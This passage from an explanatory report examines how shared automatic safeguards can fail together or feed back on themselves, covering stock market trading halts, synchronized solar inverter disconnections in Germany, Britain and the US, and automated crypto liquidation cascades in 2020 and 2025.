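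Because the average follows the price, the rule responds to the speed of a fall more than its size. If a share loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average stays only about 2.5% above the latest price, so the share can keep falling at that rate without reaching a 5% limit. A share losing 3% a minute would reach the limit in under two minutes.

SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that prices tended to return inside the earlier band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, which is when a pause should be most useful. However, they found no overall drop in cancelled trades compared with the simpler pauses of 2010.

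### August 2015: funds that lost touch with their shares

Early on Monday 24 August 2015, after markets plunged in Asia and Europe, American investors rushed to sell. Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds that trade like shares, as SPY does.

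Arbitrage normally keeps such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning the two diverged. A $65 billion fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26%, according to InvestSMART, while the index fell no more than 5.3%.

Arbitrageurs had trouble valuing the funds' holdings because many shares opened late. The New York Stock Exchange opens partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, according to the SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. But late openings cannot be the whole explanation. SPY, which tracks the same index, fell no more than 7.8%, and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 swung wildly even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

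SEC researchers Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the halts came after trading surged and the firms that usually stood ready to trade withdrew. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. Funds with high turnover were less likely to, so heavy trading in SPY may have protected it from a halt.

The halts did not cause the first falls, because a price had to drop before it could trigger one, but they probably delayed the recovery. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) points out that rising prices triggered halts too. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained that exchanges had no common method for reopening. One exchange required the reopening price to stay within a set range of the last price, which could cause repeated halts. Suppose a fund is worth $92 but trading stops at $75 and can reopen at no more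 than $79. A 5% band then limits the price to about $83. Buyers who correctly value the fund at $92 soon push the price to that limit, and trading stops again. WisdomTree sells such funds and ICI represents their managers, so both had reason to blame the exchanges, but the SEC and the exchanges later changed the reopening rules.

The market-wide pause never started because the official S&P 500 showed a fall of only 5.2%, less than the 7% needed to trigger it. The index used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. At current prices, the fall was about 8%. Outdated prices had distorted the index in the same way on the morning of 19 October 1987. A pause probably would not have helped, because SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 a.m., before a 15-minute pause would have ended.

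### China and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide trading pause in January 2016. It closed the market early on 4 and 7 January, and the authorities withdrew it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the pauses failed to steady prices, delayed their adjustment to news and contributed to volatility.

Critics blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell sooner and so make the halt more likely. Investors who have bought shares with borrowed money can normally sell a few at a time as prices fall. They cannot sell during a halt, so they have a reason to sell before it begins.

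*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a trading pause with an otherwise identical market that does not. Investors in the model trade to share risk. In the market with a pause, prices swing much more sharply and trading surges as prices approach the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a pause tends to lower share prices.

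The multiplier from the start of this report gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a market is down 6% when more bad news arrives that would by itself lower prices by another 0.5%. If $g$ is 0.3, prices fall by about 0.7% more, and the market stops short of a 7% trigger. If fear of being locked in raises $g$ to 0.6, the same news lowers prices by 1.25% and trading halts.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their predictions. Some of the evidence from China also supports them. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares that rose to their own daily price ceilings during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger. This suggests that buyers as well as sellers hurry to trade when they expect a halt, but the finding is based on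 a small group of shares.

### Four halts in March 2020

American markets next reached the 7% trigger during the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. They did so four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the S&P 500 that day | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
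| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price quotes soon became less volatile. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that selling pressure eased after the halts, according to DerivSource.

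However, three of the four halts each took up most of the first 20 minutes of the day's trading. Prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, so they would probably have become calmer without a pause. Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet effect model, questioned in an MIT Sloan article whether such frequent halts were necessary during a major fundamental shock. A pause can give buyers time to return, but it doesn't change the bad news behind a fall. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

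The Working Group also saw no evidence of a magnet effect at 7%. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% but no further, and on the other days it kept falling after the halt instead of settling near the trigger. The continued fall after the halts is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. On 16 March trading lasted about a second before the halt, so there was almost no earlier trading to study.

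The halt on 18 March is a better test because prices had been falling for two hours. Shortly before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of securities, which is some evidence against a rush to sell.

The Chinese and American findings could both be right. China's pause could shut investors out until the next trading day, while the 7% pause in the United States lasts 15 minutes, so American investors had less reason to hurry. The market has never reached the 20% trigger, which would end trading for the day, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

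### Stopping and restarting together

Four times in March 2020, an automatic signal stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive that signal. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays. A minute's delay could matter in a fall as fast as the one in 2010.

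The futures market also had its own overnight limit of 5%, which it reached before three of the four halts. Futures could not trade below that limit, so their prices gave little guidance about where shares should open. The exchange has since widened the limit to 7%. After a market-wide pause, it now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so share traders have a recent futures price to use.

In January 2017, the SEC approved new rules for trading pauses in single shares and funds. A pause now lasts until the listing exchange has reopened trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes (Federal Register, 2017). Exchanges also adopted a common procedure that extends the pause if buy and sell orders do not balance at an acceptable price (NYSE, *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*). The length of a pause therefore depends partly on whether enough traders have returned.

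A trading pause applies the same rule to everyone. It stops all trading firms at once and lets them return together in an auction, whereas in 2010 firms withdrew under their own private rules. But because the safeguard is shared, one bad input can disable it for the whole market, as the outdated index did in 2015. To guard against this kind of common-cause failure, the Working Group recommended a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500 as a backup.

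A published trigger also makes all traders worry about the same price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that the magnet effect would be weaker if exchanges halted trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price. Overnight trading on American exchanges, due to begin on 6 December 2026, will rely partly on human judgement to decide when to halt trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of 20% for most shares but no automatic pause. The listing exchange may decide to halt a share, which then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. Traders cannot know exactly when the exchange will act, so they cannot rush to trade before a set price is reached, but the exchange could also act too late.

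## Solar inverters and small generators that switch off together

Until 2011, German grid rules required small generators to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This gave them all the same trigger, as a published trading halt does for traders. The rule did no harm while such generators were rare, but by 2011 it covered solar panels with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts, three times the sudden loss that the European grid could absorb. Engineers found the danger by calculation and changed the settings before a blackout occurred. In Britain, California and Texas, similar settings did disconnect many generators at once.

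### A safety rule for local lines

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current in step with the grid. If a street loses its connection to the grid while its rooftop panels keep supplying power, the wires stay live, and a repair worker may assume they are dead. Engineers call this situation loss of mains. *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a report by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, gives human safety as a major reason for detecting it.

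A street cut off from the grid rarely produces exactly as much power as it uses, so its frequency soon drifts away from 50 Hz. An unusual frequency is therefore a useful sign that a generator has lost its connection to the grid. But the frequency of the whole grid can also drift, and then every generator measures the same sign even though none is cut off.

Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys dates the 50.2 Hz rule to 2005 and 2006, when solar power was negligible in Germany. By mid-2012 the country had about 31 GW of it, about 70% of it on low-voltage local networks. Tests of individual inverters did not reveal the danger. As DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* points out, an inverter that switched off at 50.2 Hz was following the rule, and the danger came from so many switching off at once.

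### From a surplus to a shortage

Switching off some generators is the right response to a high frequency, but the German response was far too large. Suppose a cable exporting 2 GW to Britain fails around noon, and the surplus pushes the frequency up to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of solar power then switches off, more than four times the surplus, the grid is left 7 GW short. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by the German economics ministry (BMWi), puts the European reserve at 3 GW, enough to replace two large nuclear units that fail together.

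The falling frequency could then reach the lower trip settings of other generators. ENTSO-E simulated the loss of 2 GW of demand when the grid was lightly loaded and already running at 50.1 Hz. In the simulation, about 6.3 GW of generation switched off at 50.2 Hz, even with the German and Italian repairs complete. Within seconds the frequency fell through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, disconnecting another 717 MW, and then through 49.5 Hz, disconnecting more than 5 GW. Automatic load shedding was needed to stop the fall. ENTSO-E concluded that the continental grid could tolerate the loss of at most 4.5 GW of output at 50.2 Hz.

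According to *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release from the German engineering association VDE, the grid frequency had never reached 50.2 Hz in normal operation. Döring reports that it did reach that level in Germany during two large disturbances, the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006.

Later research suggests that an ordinary fault was unlikely to cause a collapse. Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, simulated the loss of 2 GW of demand in every hour of a year. The frequency passed 50.2 Hz in almost 400 of those hours, but all of them were at night, when no more than 650 MW of generation would have disconnected. They produced a collapse only by combining low demand with strong sunshine in a way that did not occur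 in their data. The main danger was therefore a larger disturbance, like that of 2006, on a sunny day.

### One threshold or many

Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart studied the problem for the grid operators, the solar industry and VDE. Newer inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. Many older ones could only switch on or off, so the study proposed setting them to switch off at different, randomly assigned frequencies. VDE expected that the older inverters, taken together, would then behave practically the same as the newer ones.

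For gradual reduction, Döring and colleagues assumed a standard slope that gives

$$\frac{P}{P_0}=1-\frac{f-50.2}{0.05\times 50}.$$

Here $f$ is the frequency in hertz, $P_0$ is an inverter's output when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz, and $P$ is its output above that frequency. Each further tenth of a hertz lowers output by 4% of $P_0$. At 50.3 Hz, 9 GW of solar power would fall to 8.64 GW instead of to zero.

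Scattered thresholds work in a similar way. Suppose 9 GW of older units have thresholds spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, so about 69 MW switches off for each 0.01 Hz rise. With a 2 GW surplus and no other response, the frequency rises to about 50.49 Hz. By then 2 GW has switched off and supply matches demand, so the frequency stops rising and the other 7 GW keeps running.

Inverters take a moment to react, but this matters little if the frequency moves slowly. Its initial speed is roughly

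$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{50}{T}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the surplus, $P_{\text{total}}$ is total demand and $T$ is a time in seconds that depends on how much energy the spinning generators store. With demand of 220 GW and $T$ at 10 seconds, a 2 GW surplus raises the frequency by about 0.045 Hz a second. If an inverter needs 0.2 seconds to react, the response lags by only about 60 MW. With a single threshold, all 9 GW leaves, and the resulting shortage of 7 GW initially lowers the frequency by 0.16 Hz a second. At that speed it would fall from 50.2 to 49.8 Hz in 2.5 seconds.

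The scattered units do not need to communicate or have different hardware or software. Different values for one setting are enough. If 315,000 equal units each have a random threshold, about 70,000 of them switch off in this example, and chance typically changes the total power lost by only about 7 MW.

Scattering the switch-off thresholds works when the frequency is too high, because each unit that switches off reduces the surplus for the rest. The line trips of August 2003 had the opposite effect, since each one put more load on the remaining lines. Scattering fails when the frequency is too low, because each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. In ENTSO-E's simulation, the lower thresholds were already spread over four values, and the frequency fell below all of them. Generators therefore have to stay connected at low frequencies.

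If all the inverters reconnected as soon as the frequency returned to normal, they could push it back above 50.2 Hz and switch off again, which DNV calls the "yo-yo effect". To prevent this, ENTSO-E recommended that generators wait until the frequency had been stable for one to five minutes, and then increase their output by no more than 20% of maximum power each minute.

### Changing hundreds of thousands of settings

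*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary of the research, called for changes to about 315,000 solar systems larger than 10 kilowatts that had started operating since September 2005. Most needed only new software or a new setting, but an installer usually had to visit, because remote access was rare except on large systems. At 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, the work would take about three years. The estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system.

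A government order of July 2012 required the work to be finished by the end of 2014. Customers paid for it through network charges and the renewable energy levy, and owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidised price for solar power. By then the number of systems had grown to about 400,000. pv magazine reported in August 2014 that workers had finished only about half of them, partly because the job involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

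Döring and colleagues later estimated that the programme covered about 500,000 systems with 14.5 GW of capacity, including some on higher-voltage networks. They reported at the end of 2018 that the 50.2 Hz work was complete. Between 2.65 and 3.35 GW of output on low-voltage networks could still disconnect too early, an amount close to Germany's share of the European limit.

A second group of German generators, made up of 27 GW of wind, biomass and other plants, would instead switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. Germany began changing their settings in 2015, but generators across continental Europe share one frequency, so no country could remove the danger alone. Using settings from the end of 2017, Döring and colleagues found that losing 3 GW of generation could force load shedding in 341 hours of the year. Either changing the settings of the most sensitive 3 GW of generators abroad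 or holding another 1 GW of reserve would have prevented this.

Solar inverters now reduce their output progressively when the frequency is high, a Europe-wide requirement since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. The article, which reports the solar industry's view, adds that this has already helped to steady the grid.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

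Small British generators used two kinds of loss-of-mains protection. One disconnected a generator if the frequency changed faster than a set rate, because frequency usually rises or falls quickly in an area cut off from the grid. The other, called vector shift, responded to a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave. Lightning on a main line can cause such a jump without cutting off any area.

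At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and automatic equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm still cut its output by 737 MW because its voltage controls became unstable. A 244 MW steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, sets out the losses that followed.

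| Stage | Large plants | Small generators |
|---|---|---|
| First moments, including vector shift trips | 981 MW | about 150 MW |
| Frequency falling faster than 0.125 Hz a second | – | 350–430 MW |
| About a minute later | 210 MW | – |
| Frequency at 49 Hz | – | about 200 MW |
| Load shedding at 48.8 Hz | – | about 550 MW |
| About a minute and a half after the fault | 187 MW | – |

The grid operator had reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. Losses from the two large plants were just below that at first, but small generators switching off raised the early total to about 1,500 MW. The reserves might have fallen short even without the small generators' losses, because the loss of Little Barford's next turbine would have taken the large plants' losses to 1,191 MW, and several suppliers of reserve power delivered less than they had promised.

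Automatic load shedding cut off about 1.15 million customers and 892 MW of demand, but demand on the main grid fell by only about 350 MW because small generators disconnected at the same time. Some of these generators may have been on the lines that the load shedding switched off. Customers had power again within 45 minutes.

Trains of two classes also shared a threshold, and 29 of them shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. Technicians had to restart 22 of these in person. Operators cancelled 371 services, although the power cut had barely affected the supply to the tracks.

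Britain was already replacing the sensitive settings. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government and industry, explains that new requirements in 2014 covered generators above 5 MW. A programme for smaller generators, down to 50 kW, began only in 2019. According to Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme*, generators had until 31 August 2022 to remove vector shift protection and raise the rate setting to 1 Hz a second, eight times the old rate, sustained for at least half a second. After two rounds of funding, National Grid ESO had approved changes to 6,457 MW of capacity, at a cost of £11 million in payments to owners.

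### California and Texas

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 faults on major power lines in southern California. One fault, which lasted about 0.04 seconds, caused large solar plants over a wide area to cut their output by 1,178 MW, although none had lost its connection to the grid. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of this to inverters that measured the frequency incorrectly. The fault distorted the voltage wave, so the inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz, though the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. They were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at such a low frequency, which is less than one cycle of the wave.

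Another 450 MW or so paused because the voltage fell below 90% of normal. It took about two minutes to return fully. In Spain in 2025, rooftop panels disconnected because the voltage was too high.

This was a common-cause failure, since the plants did not trigger one another. The western grid was large enough to absorb it. Once engineers knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. Manufacturers recommended a longer delay before inverters react to frequency. NERC recommended that inverters that pause begin restoring output within five seconds.

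A fault near Odessa, Texas, had a similar effect on 9 May 2021. The grid lost 1,340 MW of generation, of which 1,112 MW was solar, according to NERC (2021). Some of the affected plants were up to 200 miles from the fault, according to TRC, a consultancy. The largest single cause was that one manufacturer's inverters lost synchronization with the grid's voltage, which accounted for 389 MW. A shared brand therefore explains only about a third of the solar loss, and the rest had several other causes. In June 2022 another fault near Odessa cut solar output by about 1,700 MW.

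### Which settings engineers could look up

German engineers could find the danger before an accident because they knew the important numbers. The rule stated the threshold, and VDE says installers had always set inverters as the rules required. The engineers also knew roughly how much solar capacity there was (9 GW) and how large a loss the grid could absorb (3 GW).

In Britain, the settings were written down but not fixed quickly enough. The grid operator knew about the 0.125 Hz limit and had reduced the output of one group of power stations that day so that losing them would not make the frequency fall too fast. But it did not know exactly how small generators would behave, because nobody monitored most of them in real time. Ofgem also suspected that manufacturers had built further settings into some generators' internal controls, where neither owners nor network operators could see them.

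The 57 Hz limit that tripped the Californian inverters was in a published standard as well. The standard allowed generators to disconnect below that frequency, but many manufacturers thought it required disconnection. It also contained no warning that a brief distortion could make an inverter measure the wrong frequency. ESIG's *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV* confirms that nobody had identified these problems before the fire.

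In Texas, the inverters that lost synchronization with the grid were set by default to shut down if the voltage wave suddenly shifted by more than 10 degrees of its 360-degree cycle. ERCOT (2022), the state's grid operator, describes this shutdown as a separate function from the ride-through settings, so an engineer who checked only those settings would have missed it.

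## Automatic liquidation in cryptocurrency markets from 2020 to 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, programs decide what to sell, whereas fund managers in August 2007 had at least two nights to make that decision themselves. When the value of the collateral behind a position falls below a set level, a program sells the collateral at any hour without asking the borrower. On 12 March 2020, some of the collateral auctioned by a lending program sold for nothing because hardly anyone managed to bid. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions by the usual count, most of them within an hour.

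### Loans that a program can call in

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together to record who owns cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. The Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether, also runs programs that hold and pay out money automatically. Some of these programs make loans. Such a program has no way to collect from a borrower who fails to repay, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan.

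Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give an example in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*. A user deposits 3 ether at $3,500 each, or $10,500. The program lets her borrow up to 80% of that, and she borrows the full $8,400. When ether falls to $3,300, her collateral is worth $9,900 and her limit drops to $7,920, less than she owes. Anyone may now repay half her debt, $4,200, and take $4,620 of her ether in return. People who do this are called liquidators, and most use bots to watch for such loans.

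The borrower still has 1.6 ether and owes $4,200. Her new limit is $4,224, so a further 0.6% fall in the price of ether would expose her loan to liquidation again. Liquidators who sell the ether they receive can push the price down and trigger more liquidations, a feedback loop much like the liquidity spiral of 2007.

MakerDAO, one of the four platforms in the study, auctioned collateral instead of selling it at a fixed discount. It issues DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, to people who deposit collateral worth at least 150% of what they borrow. Bidders first competed by offering to repay more of the debt in exchange for all the collateral. Once a bid covered the whole debt, they competed by accepting less collateral, and the borrower kept the rest. A lone bidder could win in the first stage at almost any price.

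### Winning bids of zero in March 2020

Ether lost 43% of its value in the crash of 12 March 2020 (Qin and colleagues date it to 13 March). Traders rushed to send transactions, but each block of the ledger has limited room, and the computers that assemble blocks give priority to transactions with the highest fees. Many liquidation bots did not adapt to the congestion, so their bids were delayed. Other liquidators bid manually and won auctions at negligible cost.

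Bidders were also short of money. *StableSims* (2022) explains that they needed DAI to bid and had to leave it locked up while the auction ran, so a bid near zero could go unchallenged. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) cites an estimate by the security company PeckShield that $8.32 million of collateral sold for 0 DAI. MakerDAO's liquidators made $13.13 million that month, about a fifth of the liquidation profits that Qin and colleagues found on four platforms over two years.

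The failed bids were largely a common-cause failure, since bots with different owners all depended on the same congested network. MakerDAO's auctions had few bidders even in normal times. They attracted an average of 1.99, so the loss of one bidder could leave the other unopposed. Qin and colleagues counted 140 liquidators on MakerDAO, against at least 600 on each of the three other platforms in their earliest versions. They counted every Ethereum address as a separate liquidator, but one firm can use several addresses, so the true numbers may be smaller. One address carried out 2,482 of the 28,138 liquidations in the study.

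The borrowers' positions were also concentrated, because so many had put up ether as collateral. Qin and colleagues calculated that if the 43% fall had been repeated in April 2021, up to $1.07 billion of collateral on MakerDAO could have been liquidated.

MakerDAO later replaced its auctions with ones that start at a high price and come down until somebody accepts. The first bidder can no longer pay nothing just because a rival is late or missing. The starting price comes from a price feed, a service that supplies asset prices to the program, so the new auctions depend on that feed being right. In November 2020, the feed used by Compound, another lending platform, gave an abnormal price for DAI, which set off a wave of liquidations and earned liquidators $8.38 million.

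### How an exchange closes a losing bet

Most cryptocurrency trading with borrowed money uses perpetual futures, which have no expiry date. Small regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the currency's. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) puts trading in perpetuals on centralised exchanges at almost $58.5 trillion in 2024. Some exchanges offer leverage of up to 125 to 1, compared with around 10 or 15 to 1 for index futures in Chicago.

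In Chitra's example, a trader posts $1,000 of collateral and takes a $10,000 position that gains when the price rises. If the asset is bitcoin at $100,000, the position is 0.1 bitcoin, and the trader will have lost the whole $1,000 if the price falls to $90,000. To avoid reaching that point, the exchange closes the position at $91,000, after a fall of 9%.

More generally, at leverage $L$ the exchange closes the position after a fall of

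$$\frac{1}{L}-m,$$

where $m$ is the safety margin as a share of the position's opening value, here 1%. At 20 times leverage the fall is 4%, and at 50 times it is only 1%.

The exchange has to sell to close the position, and when prices are falling fast, there may be no buyer near $91,000. If the exchange gets only $88,000, the trader loses $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral. The exchange's insurance fund pays the difference.

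If the fund cannot pay, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging. It picks a trader who has profited from the fall, for example one who sold 0.1 bitcoin at $100,000, and closes that trader's position against the losing one at $90,000. The trader makes $1,000 but would have made $200 more at the market price. Chitra reports that exchanges that together handle well over 95% of trading in perpetuals choose these traders by much the same formula, profit multiplied by leverage, which the exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016.

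Auto-deleveraging can stop a feedback loop because it sells nothing on the open market, but it can also start new selling. A trader may own one cryptocurrency and bet against another to balance the risk. If the exchange closes the winning bet, the trader is left with only the losing position and may have to sell it too.

### Forty minutes on 10 October 2025

Traders had been betting heavily on rising prices in early October. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that payments from buyers of perpetuals to sellers had risen from an annual rate of about 10% to nearly 30%. Then, on a Friday, President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on China by 100%. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* gives the time of his post as 4:50 p.m., after American stock markets had closed for the weekend.

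| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:57 a.m. | First tariff news of the day |
| 4:50 p.m. | Threat of a 100% increase; liquidations surge |
| 5:15 p.m. | Exchanges close $3.2 billion of positions in one minute |
| 5:16–5:27 p.m. | Hyperliquid, a large exchange, repeatedly auto-deleverages |
| 5:27 p.m. | Nearby offers to buy bitcoin perpetuals shrink to $170,000 |
| 5:30 p.m. | The surge ends |

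Most of these times come from Amberdata, a company that sells market data. It counted $6.93 billion of liquidations in the 40 minutes from 4:50 p.m., or 70% of the total it counted over 14 hours. Amberdata was puzzled that the crash came more than five hours after the morning's news. The later post explains most of that delay, but not why the worst minute came 25 minutes after the post.

Bitcoin fell almost 15% at its lowest point and ether 20%, while some smaller currencies lost about 70%. On Binance, the largest exchange for much of this trading, the Cosmos token briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent, like the shares that sold for a penny in 2010.

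Buyers had withdrawn, as they did in 2010. On seven exchanges, offers to buy bitcoin perpetuals within 0.5% of the market price averaged $18.7 million during the 40 minutes, down from $53.6 million at the start of the day's data. White reports accusations that market makers had coordinated their withdrawal. Others attributed it to ordinary caution by firms that had no duty to keep trading. Most of these exchanges have no trading pauses, so the selling continued after buyers withdrew.

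### Nineteen billion dollars or ten?

By most reports, exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions in 1.6 million accounts, but Amberdata's total is $9.89 billion. Amberdata may have left out one exchange, Hyperliquid. Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, lists $10.08 billion of liquidations on Hyperliquid, $4.58 billion on Bybit and $2.31 billion on Binance. Subtracting Hyperliquid's share from $19 billion leaves about $9 billion, close to Amberdata's figure. This is only a guess, because Amberdata used Hyperliquid's data for other measurements and did not break down its liquidation total by exchange. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation files, which makes any total hard to check.

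Both figures count the full size of the liquidated positions, not what traders lost. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, describes $19.3 billion as "value destroyed", but at 10 times leverage, the collateral behind $19 billion of positions would be about $1.9 billion.

The value of open positions fell 25% from its peak by Amberdata's count and 30% by Galaxy's, and Garcia Seuma found a 24.6% fall for bitcoin perpetuals on Binance. Amberdata's figure dropped by $19.2 billion during the worst 40 minutes, and the liquidations Amberdata recorded can account for at most 36% of that. Lower prices also reduced the dollar value of positions that stayed open, some traders closed theirs by choice, and Amberdata may have missed some liquidations.

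### One exchange's price for a digital dollar

Many traders on Binance had posted collateral in USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar. During the crash, USDe fell to about $0.67 on Binance but stayed within 0.3% of a dollar on Curve and Uniswap, two trading platforms that run on a blockchain. Binance valued the collateral at the price on its own market, so traders could lose their positions even if USDe held its value everywhere else.

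If the trader in the earlier example had posted 1,000 USDe instead of $1,000, the collateral would be worth $670 at a price of $0.67 per USDe. The exchange would close the position after bitcoin fell 5.7% instead of 9%. Real exchanges also discount risky collateral, so an even smaller fall would close the position.

This began as a common-cause failure, with one faulty price reaching thousands of accounts, but the liquidations could also trigger more liquidations. When an exchange sells a liquidated account's collateral in its own market, it lowers the price it uses to value the collateral in other accounts.

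Binance later paid $283 million to customers it had wrongly liquidated because of such prices, according to White. The price feed therefore appears to have done real harm on Binance, but it does not explain the larger liquidations that Galaxy reports for Hyperliquid. Technical failures made matters worse on several exchanges, and some customers could not add collateral while the exchange closed their positions.

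FTI says that several exchanges have since lowered their leverage limits, discounted fragile collateral more heavily and announced plans to combine prices from several markets. A combined price is harder for one thin market to distort. But if many exchanges used the same combined price, an error in it would affect all of them at once.

### Taking profits from the winners

Hyperliquid publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct its auto-deleveraging. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) finds about 16 rounds in 11 minutes, involving $2.1 billion of positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds a similar total of $2.05 billion across 75 currencies, much of it within five minutes.

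Exchanges had designed the procedure to be used once, in an emergency. Using it repeatedly is harder because the exchange must decide how much profit to take from winning traders before it knows what price the losing positions will fetch. Chitra and colleagues estimate that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to. The best alternative method they tested on the same data would have taken about $3 million too much.

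Binance also closed winning positions, although its insurance fund still held roughly $1 billion after paying out about $188 million that day. Chitra thinks Binance overused this procedure far more than Hyperliquid did, but the comparison is much less certain because Binance does not publish a full record of its decisions.

Chitra proved that no method can fully keep the exchange solvent, protect its future revenue and treat traders fairly at the same time. By late November, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was almost half its level before the crash. Some traders blamed aggressive auto-deleveraging, but FTI reported a fall of more than 40% across the market by December, so Hyperliquid's rules may have contributed little to the decline.

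### What the liquidation rules added

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, using Hyperliquid's public record of trades. It estimates that each dollar of forced selling led to another 10 to 20 cents of it, a branching ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. By the multiplier formula, that would enlarge the initial forced selling by 11% to 25%. Hyperliquid's liquidation rules closed an enormous number of positions, but most of these liquidations were not caused by earlier ones there.

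The exchange's design helped keep the ratio low. A backstop took over 63% of the forced selling directly, so those positions never reached the market, where they could have pushed the price down.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* acknowledges an important gap in the estimate. A forced sale on one exchange can lower prices on others and cause liquidations there, which then lower prices on the first. Suppose there are three equal exchanges, and each dollar of forced selling leads to 15 cents more on the same exchange and 25 cents more on each of the other two. An observer of one exchange would see a ratio of 0.15, but the ratio for the whole market would be 0.65, enough to nearly triple the initial selling. Nobody has measured the links between exchanges on 10 October.

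The concentration of liquidations in 40 minutes does not prove a cascade, although Amberdata treats it as proof. If bad news alone lowers bitcoin's price by 9% in a few minutes, exchanges will close every position like the one in Chitra's example in those minutes, even if none of the sales moves the price.

Garcia Seuma's other study also suggests that the news was the cause. A market drifting towards collapse should take longer and longer to settle after small disturbances, which leaves a trace in its prices. The study looked for this trace before seven crashes, using 39 combinations of settings for each. The trace was common before five crashes but almost absent before those of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. Positions and order flow did show the trace in October 2025, so the market may not have been entirely healthy beforehand. With only seven crashes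 studied, the distinction between crashes that build gradually and those caused by sudden news is still a hypothesis.

Much of the fall in prices probably happened because buyers withdrew. During the crash, a trade of a given size moved the price three to nine times as far as usual. Bitcoin and small currencies were subject to the same kind of liquidation rule, but the small currencies, which had fewer buyers to begin with, fell several times as far. Leverage may also have differed between them, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

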